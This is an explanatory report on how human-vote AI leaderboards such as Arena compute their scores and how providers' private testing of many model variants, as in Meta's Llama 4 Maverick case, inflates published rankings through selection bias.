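# Adaptive overfitting to human-vote AI leaderboards

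## How human votes become a ranking

A human-vote leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers to the same prompt they prefer. Adaptive overfitting happens when a provider (a company or laboratory that submits models) keeps adjusting its models to the leaderboard and they climb further than they have improved. Overfitting means fitting the chance features of one set of data along with its real pattern, and it is adaptive when each new submission depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, a provider may try several variants of a model on the leaderboard, publish the score of the one voters liked best, and use what it learned to train the next model. Each of these steps can raise the score, but only part of the increase may come from a better model.

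Arena, the largest human-vote leaderboard, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique led from the AI model provider Cohere, calls the platform the de facto standard for comparing generative models.

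### From a prompt to a vote

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes several problems with such tests. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which can then do well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Multiple-choice questions also miss most of what people do with a chatbot. Poems and travel plans have no answer key, and for many harder tasks experts cannot agree on one.

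Arena's remedy was to let the public write the questions and judge the answers. A visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The platform reveals the names only after the vote. Each comparison that ends in a vote is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the visitor knows the names do not count towards the ranking, and some of the models in battles are unreleased ones under code names.

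Chiang and colleagues had voters pick the better of two answers instead of giving marks out of ten, because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. Picking the better answer is easier for voters than grading. By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles again, without seeing the models' names and with a search engine available to check facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The agreement is respectable for an anonymous crowd, but an answer can still win votes while being wrong.

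### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each one wins. That share depends heavily on the opponents, however, and a model that met mostly weak ones would look better than it is. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength number and derives from two such numbers the chance that one beats the other. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

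P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. The odds that a model of strength a beats one of strength b, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are e^(a − b), so a − b is the natural logarithm of those odds.

The formula can rank models that have not been compared directly, because odds multiply along a chain. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%. Each win rate is equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1, so the formula gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against C, a predicted win rate of 69%.

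Arena cannot observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, finding the set of strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. For any trial set of strengths, the formula assigns a probability to the outcome of every battle. The procedure adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the strengths until the sum is as large as possible. At that point, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model, given the opponents it faced, equals its actual number of wins. Arena shows some pairs more often than others because it directs votes towards pairs whose order is still uncertain. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each battle by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn, so that frequently shown pairs count no more than rare ones.

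At first the platform used the Elo system from chess, which updates two ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from the research group that then ran the platform, announced the change to Bradley–Terry. Unlike a chess player, who improves with practice, a released model usually stays the same, and the operator has the full history of battles. All the votes can therefore go into one calculation that ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

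The last step is a change of scale. The published Arena score is

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

where 400 / ln 10 is about 173.7. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between objects designed by AI models, uses the same conversion. It makes a lead of 400 points equal to odds of 10 to 1. The constant 1000 has no meaning of its own, because only differences between scores enter the formula. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the rescaling "purely cosmetic". They describe it as multiplying by 400, which is right for strengths in base-10 logarithms; strengths in natural logarithms, as here, need the factor of 173.7.

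A model with a 20-point lead has odds of 10^(20/400), or 1.122 to 1, which is a win rate of 1.122 / 2.122, or 52.9%. Ties count as half a win, so the leader could win 40.4% of battles outright, lose 34.6% and tie the other 25%. A 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. Margins at the top of the board are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than the second model and 34 more than the fifteenth. The formula gives it a win rate of 51% against the second model and 55% against the fifteenth.

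### How precise a score is

A score from a finite number of votes estimates the model's true score, which this report defines as the score the model would get from unlimited votes by the same population of voters. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically is from the true score. Deriving the standard error takes only a few lines in the simplest case.

Let a model fight n battles against opponents of exactly its own strength, whose scores are already known, with no ties. Each battle is then a coin toss. The share of wins has a variance of ½ × ½ / n, so its standard error is 1 / (2√n). The strength is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. Near p = ½ this logarithm changes four times as fast as p does. The standard error of the strength is therefore 4 × 1 / (2√n) = 2 / √n, and on the Arena scale

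standard error ≈ 173.7 × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

That comes to about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

Battles between unevenly matched models give less information about their strengths. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) approximates the variance of a model's estimated strength as 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's battles, where p is its probability of winning each one. An even match adds 0.25 to that sum and a match with a 90% favourite adds only 0.09, so Arena has good reason to pair models of similar strength.

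Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside each score, 1.96 standard errors to either side. If one could repeat the whole collection of votes many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. The sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that computes the leaderboard, has a variance of 10.85 for one model. The square root is 3.3, and 1.96 times that gives the 6.5 points on either side that the same output shows. The simple formula comes close to the intervals on Arena's board of mid-November 2026:

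| Votes for the model | Standard error by the formula | 95% interval by the formula | Interval Arena printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 819 | 12.1 | ±23.8 | ±21 |
| 4,273 | 5.3 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | 2.4 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | 1.2 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

The formula makes two simplifications that have opposite effects on the interval. It ignores ties, which make real scores steadier than coin tosses would be. When Arena leaves ties out, its top model keeps 3,309 of its 4,273 votes, so nearly a quarter of its battles were ties, and the interval widens from ±10 to ±13. The formula also treats the opponents' scores as exact when they are estimates too. That probably explains why the printed intervals stop shrinking as fast as the formula predicts once a model has tens of thousands of votes.

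Neighbouring models' scores often differ by less than these errors, so Arena publishes a rank spread beside each rank. The best rank a model could hold is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. The leader on the mid-November board had 1,526 ± 10, so its interval began at 1,516. Its spread was 1 to 3, because the third model, at 1,511 ± 6, reached 1,517, while the fourth, at 1,507 ± 6, reached only 1,513. Further down, where scores are closer together, a model in 24th place with 3,995 votes had a spread from 9 to 50. A rank based on very few votes means almost nothing. On LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a board from that December, the model in first place had 179 votes, an interval of ±47 and a spread from 1 to 38.

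Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether the models differ, since both scores are unlikely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions at once. When two scores are measured equally well, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score. With 3,000 votes for each model, the standard error of the difference is 9 points, so luck would not usually produce a 20-point lead, even though the two ±12 intervals overlap. With 1,000 votes each, it is 15.5 points, and two equally good models would end up 20 or more points apart about one time in five. Establishing a seven-point lead, such as the one at the top in November, takes about 19,000 votes for each model.

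When margins are small, the order at the top can also depend on a few votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that reversing three of them changed which model came first. Random changes barely moved the ranking, but first place in that data was still nearly a tie.

### What the fit takes for granted

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some hold better than others.

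The ranking method assumes that a model stays the same. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version scored 1,152, so the pooled score had been inaccurate for both.

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. If A is favored over B and B over C, then A must be favored over C, with odds equal to the product of the other two. But real models' relative strength varies by topic. In a small test, Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of those about films. An Arena score therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The confidence intervals allow for some of this because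 the platform computes them with the "sandwich" estimator, which remains valid in large samples when the formula is only roughly true.

Comparisons must also link all the models, directly or through others, or the fit cannot place them on a common scale. Voters should also apply the same standards throughout. They seem to have become harder to please, but the evidence is reassuring for rankings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes on models that never changed, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

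The assumption in the fit that matters most for overfitting is that the battles behind each published score are a fair sample of what that model can do. As Singh and colleagues point out, this fails if a provider tests several variants and publishes one because its score came out high. A variant that happened to meet generous voters is more likely to be chosen, so its published score will on average be too high. The formula doesn't correct for this because it uses the chosen variant's wins and losses without accounting for the unpublished variants. It therefore gives the same ±10 as it would if the chosen variant had been the provider's only entry. The sandwich estimator doesn't correct the bias either, since it only guards against a wrong formula.

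### Luck, quality and taste

When a tested variant scores higher than its siblings, the lead can have three sources, and usually it has some of each.

Luck comes from the particular votes the variant received. Singh and colleagues isolated it by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21, so a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce.

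Quality is the part that would also help other people with other tasks, such as sounder reasoning, fewer errors and code that runs. The votes do reflect quality, though slightly less clearly than the Berkeley students' judgments. In the battles the students judged again, Arena's voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b 81% of the time, compared with 87% and 89% for the students.

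Taste is the part that pleases Arena's voters on Arena's prompts but does not carry over elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues expected those voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those asked in a hospital or a law firm. Voters may also reward how an answer looks. LMSYS (2024) added the length of answers and their use of headers, bold type and lists to the Bradley–Terry fit to separate a model's strength from its style. A provider can train towards such preferences, knowingly or not. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, the model did far better on a test built from Arena prompts but gained little on other tasks.

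Luck is the gap between a variant's score and its true score, while the true score includes both quality and taste, so detecting each takes different evidence. Suppose a variant leads its siblings by 20 points, of which 8 are luck, 5 taste and 7 quality. In new votes cast after the provider chose the variant, the lead should shrink to about 12 points, because the new voters have no reason to repeat the chance results that favored it. More votes of the same kind will not shrink the lead further, because the new voters share the old voters' taste. Isolating the 7 points of quality requires testing the variant off the platform, with other people and other work.

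Taste is harder to separate from quality than luck is. A friendlier answer is a real improvement for someone who wants one, and a long answer full of headings may suit a student but annoy an engineer. Whether a gain counts as taste depends on where else people expect the model to be useful, which no number of Arena votes can determine.

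## What was found about private testing before release

A provider can pick out a lucky score only if it has several variants and can keep the other scores to itself. Arena allows this through private testing, in which unreleased variants compete under code names and only the provider learns their scores. Near the end of a model's development, a company often has several candidates that are each better at different tasks, and users' votes help it choose between them. Private testing becomes selective disclosure when the company publishes the chosen variant's score and keeps the others hidden.

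Outsiders could not tell from Arena's published data how often this happened, because the operators had removed battles with unreleased models. Singh and colleagues therefore collected their own battles in early 2025. They published the results that April and later presented them at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### How the audit traced the variants

The audit began with Cohere's complaint that its open model Aya Expanse, entered in October 2024, appeared in few battles compared with proprietary models. When Cohere staff asked the operators about this in November, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants at once.

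Cohere has a stake in the outcome because it competes on the leaderboard, and eight of the paper's 13 authors worked there. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory whose models also appear on Arena. Cohere ran private variants for the study to measure how much a provider could gain from them, and says it had never run any before. The paper discloses Cohere's role, and its appendix lists every code name with sample answers so that other providers can check the attributions.

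From January to March 2025, a script opened Arena in a web browser and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 on each day of collection. It prompted the models to identify themselves, sometimes with an instruction to give only their name and who had trained them. It then sent a question both models would answer correctly, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The script stored the answers with the model names that Arena showed after the vote. Unreleased variants had code names such as "kronus" or "goose". Arena does not count votes cast after a model has revealed its identity, so the collection should not have affected the ranking. A smaller crawl of the vision leaderboard, where people ask about images, added about 500 battles between 9 and 28 March.

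When a code-named model consistently named one company, the researchers attributed it to that company. Kronus, for instance, identified itself as Meta's Llama in 73 answers.

A model's answer is imperfect evidence of who made it. Models repeat what their training data or hidden instructions contain, and a model built on another company's model may give that company's name. In the audit, six code-named entries answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, but the researchers reassigned them to Arena because their names marked them as Arena's experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model. Two Nvidia variants answered that they were Llama Nemotron, which Nvidia builds on Meta's Llama. If they had answered only "Llama", the researchers would have counted them as Meta's. Other companies can also download and modify Llama, so a few of the variants attributed to Meta could belong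 to someone else.

Some attributions also rest on very little evidence. Answers from Google's "enigma" named Google 220 times, but seven variants called "unicorn-engine", numbered 1 to 7, are attributed to Meta based on 18 answers in total. Two of those variants gave only one answer each. Of the 37 answers from Amazon's "raspberry", three named Amazon and most did not disclose the model's identity.

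These weaknesses do not change the overall finding much. Without the unicorn-engines, Meta would still have 20 variants on the main leaderboard, each with at least eight answers naming Meta or its Llama. The method also correctly attributed the six Cohere variants, whose owner the researchers knew.

The audit probably missed some variants. Another 14 models, with code names including "dasher", "dancer" and "prancer", never gave a usable answer. At 150 battles a day, the sample amounts to about 39 days of collection, less than half of the three months. A variant that took part in 1% of Arena's battles would be absent from a single day's sample about 22% of the time (0.99^150), so a test lasting only a day or two could be missed. The crawl also left out Arena's specialized leaderboards for coding.

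### The counts by provider

The table gives the variants that Singh and colleagues traced to each provider and the number of that provider's public models that appeared in the same battles. It follows the paper's list of code names, which totals 75 variants across the two leaderboards, but the paper's text gives a total of 64.

| Provider | Private variants, main leaderboard | Further private variants, vision leaderboard | Public models seen |
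|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| StepFun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reka | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Meta, Google and Amazon account for 44 of the 56 variants on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. Company size does not fully explain this pattern, since Reka and StepFun, two smaller companies, each had a variant in testing, while the audit traced none to Anthropic.

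Meta tested the 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The paper says in one place that all 27 appeared in March, but its records include February battles for two of them. The testing was still concentrated in time, as 13 of the 27 had their busiest day in the sample between 10 and 19 March.

The number of variants competing to become Meta's leaderboard entry may have been well below 27. Meta was preparing more than one model, and some of the code names may have belonged to candidates for its other models. Two code names can also refer to the same model, as they did when Cohere entered one model twice.

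Singh and colleagues' sample covers January to March 2025, which may not have been a typical quarter. They acknowledge that it coincided with Meta's launch and that they may have undercounted providers who released less in those months. They have only indirect evidence for earlier periods. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with another model. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop two leading models within a week unless it was testing several at once. That is plausible, but a company that updates one model often could produce the same sequence. Their NeurIPS presentation used the same sample, so it adds no evidence about later periods.

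### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a provider tuning a model for Arena came from the same launch. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put Maverick in second place, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

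Researchers who read Meta's documentation then noticed that the version on Arena was not the one people could download. Meta had disclosed the difference by describing the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", but in a place where many readers missed it. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher and blogger, told The Verge that he regretted not reading the small print and that the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that had earned it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers had found that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms than on Arena.

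Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimized for chat and also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, separately denied a rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven results on early technical problems at the services that ran the models.

Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It wrote that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. Arena also promised to update its rules. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing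 ones.

The published battles suggested what voters had liked. The Decoder reported that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It ranked second, but fifth under style control, Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

The drop from second to 32nd may exaggerate the difference in scores, since The Decoder cautioned that neighboring models often scored only marginally apart. The two ranks belong to different models, so luck in the votes is probably not the main reason for the gap. New votes from the same public would most likely have favored the experimental version again, because Meta had tuned it for conversation. Some of its advantage must have come from voters' taste. Length and formatting do not seem to account for all of the advantage, since the experimental version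 still ranked fifth after Arena adjusted for them. The rest could come from a friendlier tone, which the adjustment does not cover, or from better answers.

The episode is therefore better evidence of tuning for voters than of picking a lucky top score. For several days, the leaderboard also displayed the score of a model that the public could not download, although Arena later wrote in its reply to the audit that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

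Singh and colleagues do not show that the experimental Maverick was the highest scorer among the 27 variants. They never saw the private variants' scores, and they do not match any code name to the experimental version. In the abstract of the conference paper, they come close to implying that it was the highest scorer when they write that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. Meta may have picked the experimental version for its Arena score, for other reasons or for both.

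Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That fits what outsiders had found about Maverick, but it is a different kind of selection from privately comparing variants on Arena, and it does not show how many variants Meta compared there.

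### Who knew and who could take part

Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that let a few preferred providers test many variants at once. They infer this partly from the uneven counts and the absence of academic laboratories. In its reply, Arena denies that the policy was unstated or favored anyone. It says it published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as the platform has room for. Arena says larger companies test more because they develop more models.

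Arena's operators also say they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, counting vision models, between January 2025 and their reply. They say this was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, which would mean roughly three to five for each of those companies. The audit had traced three variants to OpenAI and one to xAI over a shorter period, so Arena's figure fits the suspicion that the audit missed some.

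The nine tests are good evidence that Arena let even a critic use private testing, but weaker evidence that everyone had known about it. Cohere says it learned only in November that others were testing several variants in parallel, although it had been entering public models since March 2024. If a provider in regular contact with the operators did not know, smaller laboratories may not have known either.

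The written rules help to explain the disagreement. Under a mid-2025 revision of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators add an unreleased model under an anonymous label and keep it in battles until its score settles or the provider withdraws it. They then privately share the score and up to 20% of the votes with the provider, and remove the model. The revision also allows all providers to test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena had promised in its reply to the audit to state this explicitly in a future version, which suggests that earlier versions had not. A careful reader of the earlier rules could have learned that private testing existed, but probably not that a company could run dozens of variants.

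Providers can also take part only if there is space, and the policy does not explain how the operators divide it when too many apply. LMArena calls its decisions about which models to evaluate in general "rather ad-hoc" and says it bases them on the community's perceived interest. Such a rule would tend to favor famous companies even if nobody intended it to. Still, Singh and colleagues do not report a case in which Arena refused a provider's request to test privately.

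Arena's explanation that larger companies develop more models accounts for only part of the pattern. OpenAI had nine public models in the sample and three private variants, while Meta had three public models and 43 private variants. Anthropic had five public models and no private variants that the audit could trace. The approaching Llama 4 launch explains why Meta was testing, but the audit found far fewer variants from other companies that released major models in the same months. Meta seems to have chosen to use private testing more heavily than its competitors.

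There is strong evidence that providers used private testing very unequally, and fairly good evidence that not all of them knew how extensively they could use it. The evidence that Arena reserved it for favored providers is much weaker. A provider missing from the list may not have known about the option, may have had nothing to test, or may have chosen not to use it. Academic laboratories, for example, may rarely have several unreleased chatbots ready at once.

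Arena does not seem to dispute that Meta tested 27 variants. Its reply lists several of the audit's claims as incorrect, but not that one. One of the changes Arena announced applies when more than ten models have been in private testing at the same time.

Equal access would not remove the problem of selective disclosure. In their first public response to the audit, Arena's operators said that providers could not simply report their highest test score, because Arena publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a provider can get around this by releasing whichever variant scored highest. He asked for a note beside each top-ranked model stating how many variants its provider had tried and what the others had scored. He argued that this would let readers distinguish a family of models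 that scores well throughout from a single variant that happened to suit the voters.

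## Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

Luck raises the best of several scores by an amount that depends on how many variants the provider tested, how many votes each one received and how much their true scores differ. With a few assumptions about the errors, these three quantities are enough to calculate the selection bias, which is the average amount by which the top-scoring variant's measured score exceeds its true score.

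### Identical variants

Suppose a provider enters N copies of one model and publishes the highest score. The copies have the same true score, but different voters judge each one, so each measured score has its own random error. A single score is too low about half the time. The highest of N scores is too low only if all N are, which happens one time in four with two copies and about one time in a thousand with ten.

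Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is too high on average whenever the scores vary. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score is no higher than x. The best of N scores is no higher than x only if all N scores are, and the chance of that is F(x)^N. When F(x) is between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the best score is more likely than a single score to be above x.

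The size of the excess depends on the shape of the errors. If they follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard error s, then

selection bias = s × m_N, where m_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N − 1) dz

Here m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density at z is φ(z), and the chance that a draw falls below z is Φ(z). The integral weights each value z by the chance that one of the N draws lands there and the other N − 1 fall below it.

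For two copies, the average of the larger error can be found without an integral. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Since the errors average zero, the larger one averages half the average distance between them. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an analysis of selection bias in randomized experiments, derives the result this way for two independent normal errors. When their standard errors are equal, the result is s/√π, or 0.56 s. For larger N, the integral has to be evaluated numerically. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of judging and selection procedures, gives 1.539 s for N = 10 and 2.249 s for N = 50.

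On Arena's scale, the standard error of a score is about 11.0 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000. The selection bias for identical copies is then:

| Copies tested | Expected maximum | Bias at 1,000 votes each | Bias at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 points | 12.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 points | 14.3 points |

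The first few extra copies increase the bias most. Going from one copy to two adds 0.56 standard errors, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 0.25. For very large N, the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln N), and Singh and colleagues use this simpler formula. It overstates the bias at realistic numbers of copies. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, it gives 17.7 points instead of 14.3.

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes each copy gets, so halving it takes four times as many votes. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that the same rule holds even when the competitors' errors are correlated.

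Economists call the effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In classroom auctions that Arbuzov cites, students bid for a jar worth $8.00, and the winning bid averaged $10.01.

AI leaderboards show the effect too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) took 14 leaderboards based on fixed sets of tasks and randomly split each set in half, 200 times over. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The average gap between the top model's two scores was 2.38 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for the model in fourth place. Because each half contained only half the tasks, the gaps would be smaller on full-size tests, by a factor of about √2. These leaderboards don't use human votes, and the selection was among all the models on a board, not among one provider's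 variants. But the cause is the same, so whichever model is in first place probably has a somewhat inflated score even without private testing.

### Variants that really differ

Providers rarely test identical copies of a model. When some variants are better than others, the gain from choosing the highest scorer is partly real and partly luck.

Let the variants' true scores be spread around the family's average with standard deviation t. A measured score is the family average plus a real difference plus an error. When the real differences and the errors are independent, their variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The winner's expected lead over the average variant is therefore

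expected lead = m_N × √(t² + s²)

To see how much of this is real, consider all the variants that score 30 points above their family's average. Some really are 30 points better. Others are 20 points better and were lucky, or 40 points better and were unlucky. Variants that are 20 points better are more common than variants that are 40 points better, so the lucky ones outnumber the unlucky ones. If both the true scores and the errors are normal, the real share of any lead is on average

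real share = t² / (t² + s²)

and the rest, s² / (t² + s²), is luck. Arbuzov calls the real share the reliability of a score.

Suppose a provider tests 27 variants, the number the audit traced to Meta on the main leaderboard, and each gets 3,000 votes. Outsiders don't know how much Meta's variants differed, so this example assumes that t is 15 points. With s at 6.3, the variances are 225 for the real differences and about 40 for the errors. The measured scores therefore have a standard deviation of √265, or 16.3 points, and the winner's expected lead over the family's average is 2.0 × 16.3, or about 33 points. Luck accounts for 40/265 (15%) of that lead, or about 5 points, and real differences account for the other 28. If the family's average true score were 1,400, the provider would publish about 1,433 for a model whose true score was about 1,428.

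The split changes a great deal with t. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Spread of true scores (t) | Expected lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 15 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When variants differ more in true quality, the winner's lead is larger and less of it is due to luck. Small errors decide which of several nearly tied variants comes first, but the best variant usually wins when they are far apart. De la Pena and colleagues prove that real differences cannot raise the selection bias above its level for identical variants, because the winner's error can never exceed the largest error in the group, and the winner is sure to have that error only when the variants are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) found the same pattern in simulated business decisions. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's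 Curse"* changed the numbers in the original paper, but the disappointment after choosing the best-looking option still shrank as the options' true values moved apart.

Testing more variants increases the real gain and the luck in the same proportion, so luck makes up 15% of the lead in the example whether the provider tests 10 variants or 50. Collecting fewer votes increases luck's share. With 1,000 votes per variant instead of 3,000, the real gain falls from 28 to 24 points and the luck grows from 5 to 13. The expected lead in the published score therefore rises from 33 to 37 points, even though the provider would choose a slightly worse model.

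The distinction matters in the dispute over the audit. Singh and colleagues call the whole expected lead "bias" and point out that it remains even with unlimited votes. They put it at about 56 points for 50 variants with a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from Arena, objects that this mixes real differences between models with luck, and that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena is right about the arithmetic. The exact formula gives a lead of 47 points in this case, of which only about 4 are luck.

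The remaining 43 points are a real advantage over a provider that had to choose its model without seeing any votes, so Singh and colleagues are right that a weaker model family can overtake a stronger one this way. Those points can reflect voters' taste as well as the model's quality, since the true score includes both. Similarly, in Arbuzov's model of a leaderboard judged by AI models, adding judges reduces how much the winner's score is overstated, but only down to a floor set by the preferences the judges share.

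### What fresh votes do

Fresh votes, the ones that voters cast after the provider has chosen, contain no selection bias. How quickly they correct the published score depends on what happens to the old votes. If the operator pools n0 testing votes with n1 fresh ones, the score is roughly an average of the two periods, weighted by their votes. The testing period contributes its bias and the fresh period contributes none, so

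remaining bias = original bias × n0 / (n0 + n1)

With 3,000 testing votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the bias remains. The bias falls from 12.7 points to 7.6 for 27 identical copies, and from about 5 to 3 for the variants with a 15-point spread. Halving it takes as many fresh votes as testing votes, and reducing it to a tenth takes nine times as many.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because the platform keeps collecting votes. That is fair for a model that stays on the board for a long time. If 3,000 of its 20,000 votes came from testing, only 15% of the bias remains, which is less than 2 points even if the model was chosen as the best of 27 identical copies.

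The bias can be largest in the first days after a release, when a score probably gets the most attention. LMArena says it used to announce a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The first published score could therefore be based entirely on testing votes and contain the full bias. LMArena has since promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. If it pooled those votes with 2,000 from testing, half the bias would remain when LMArena removed the label.

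The operator can also leave the testing votes out of the published score. This removes all of the selection bias, however many variants the provider tried, but makes the score less precise. A score from 2,000 fresh votes has a standard error of 7.8 points, compared with about 5 for all 5,000 votes. In the example with a 15-point spread, the typical error, including bias, would be 5.6 points for the pooled score and 7.8 for the score from fresh votes alone. Pooling is thus more accurate for that one model, but it consistently favors providers that test many variants.

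Fresh votes also reduce the bias more efficiently than extra testing votes. Doubling the testing votes of 27 identical copies would take 81,000 more votes and remove 29% of the bias. Giving 3,000 fresh votes to the winner alone would remove half of it, or all of it if the operator dropped the old votes. But when the variants differ, extra testing votes also help the provider choose a better model, which fresh votes don't do.

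Medical researchers face the same choice when they test several treatments in a trial, keep the one that looks best and continue with new patients. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* warns that the usual estimate is too high, "potentially seriously so", because it ignores how the researchers picked the treatment. Khan, Kimani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials* that an analysis combining data from both stages has to adjust for the selection in the first. Trial statisticians can do this because they know how many treatments entered the first stage and how each one did.

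### What one published score leaves out

Leaderboard readers usually don't know how many versions of a model a provider tested or how much those versions differed. Suppose a new model scores 1,433, with a 95% interval of ±12, based on 3,000 votes. If it was the provider's only entry, the interval can be read as usual. If it was the best of 27 identical copies, the true score is more likely to be around 1,420, just outside the interval.

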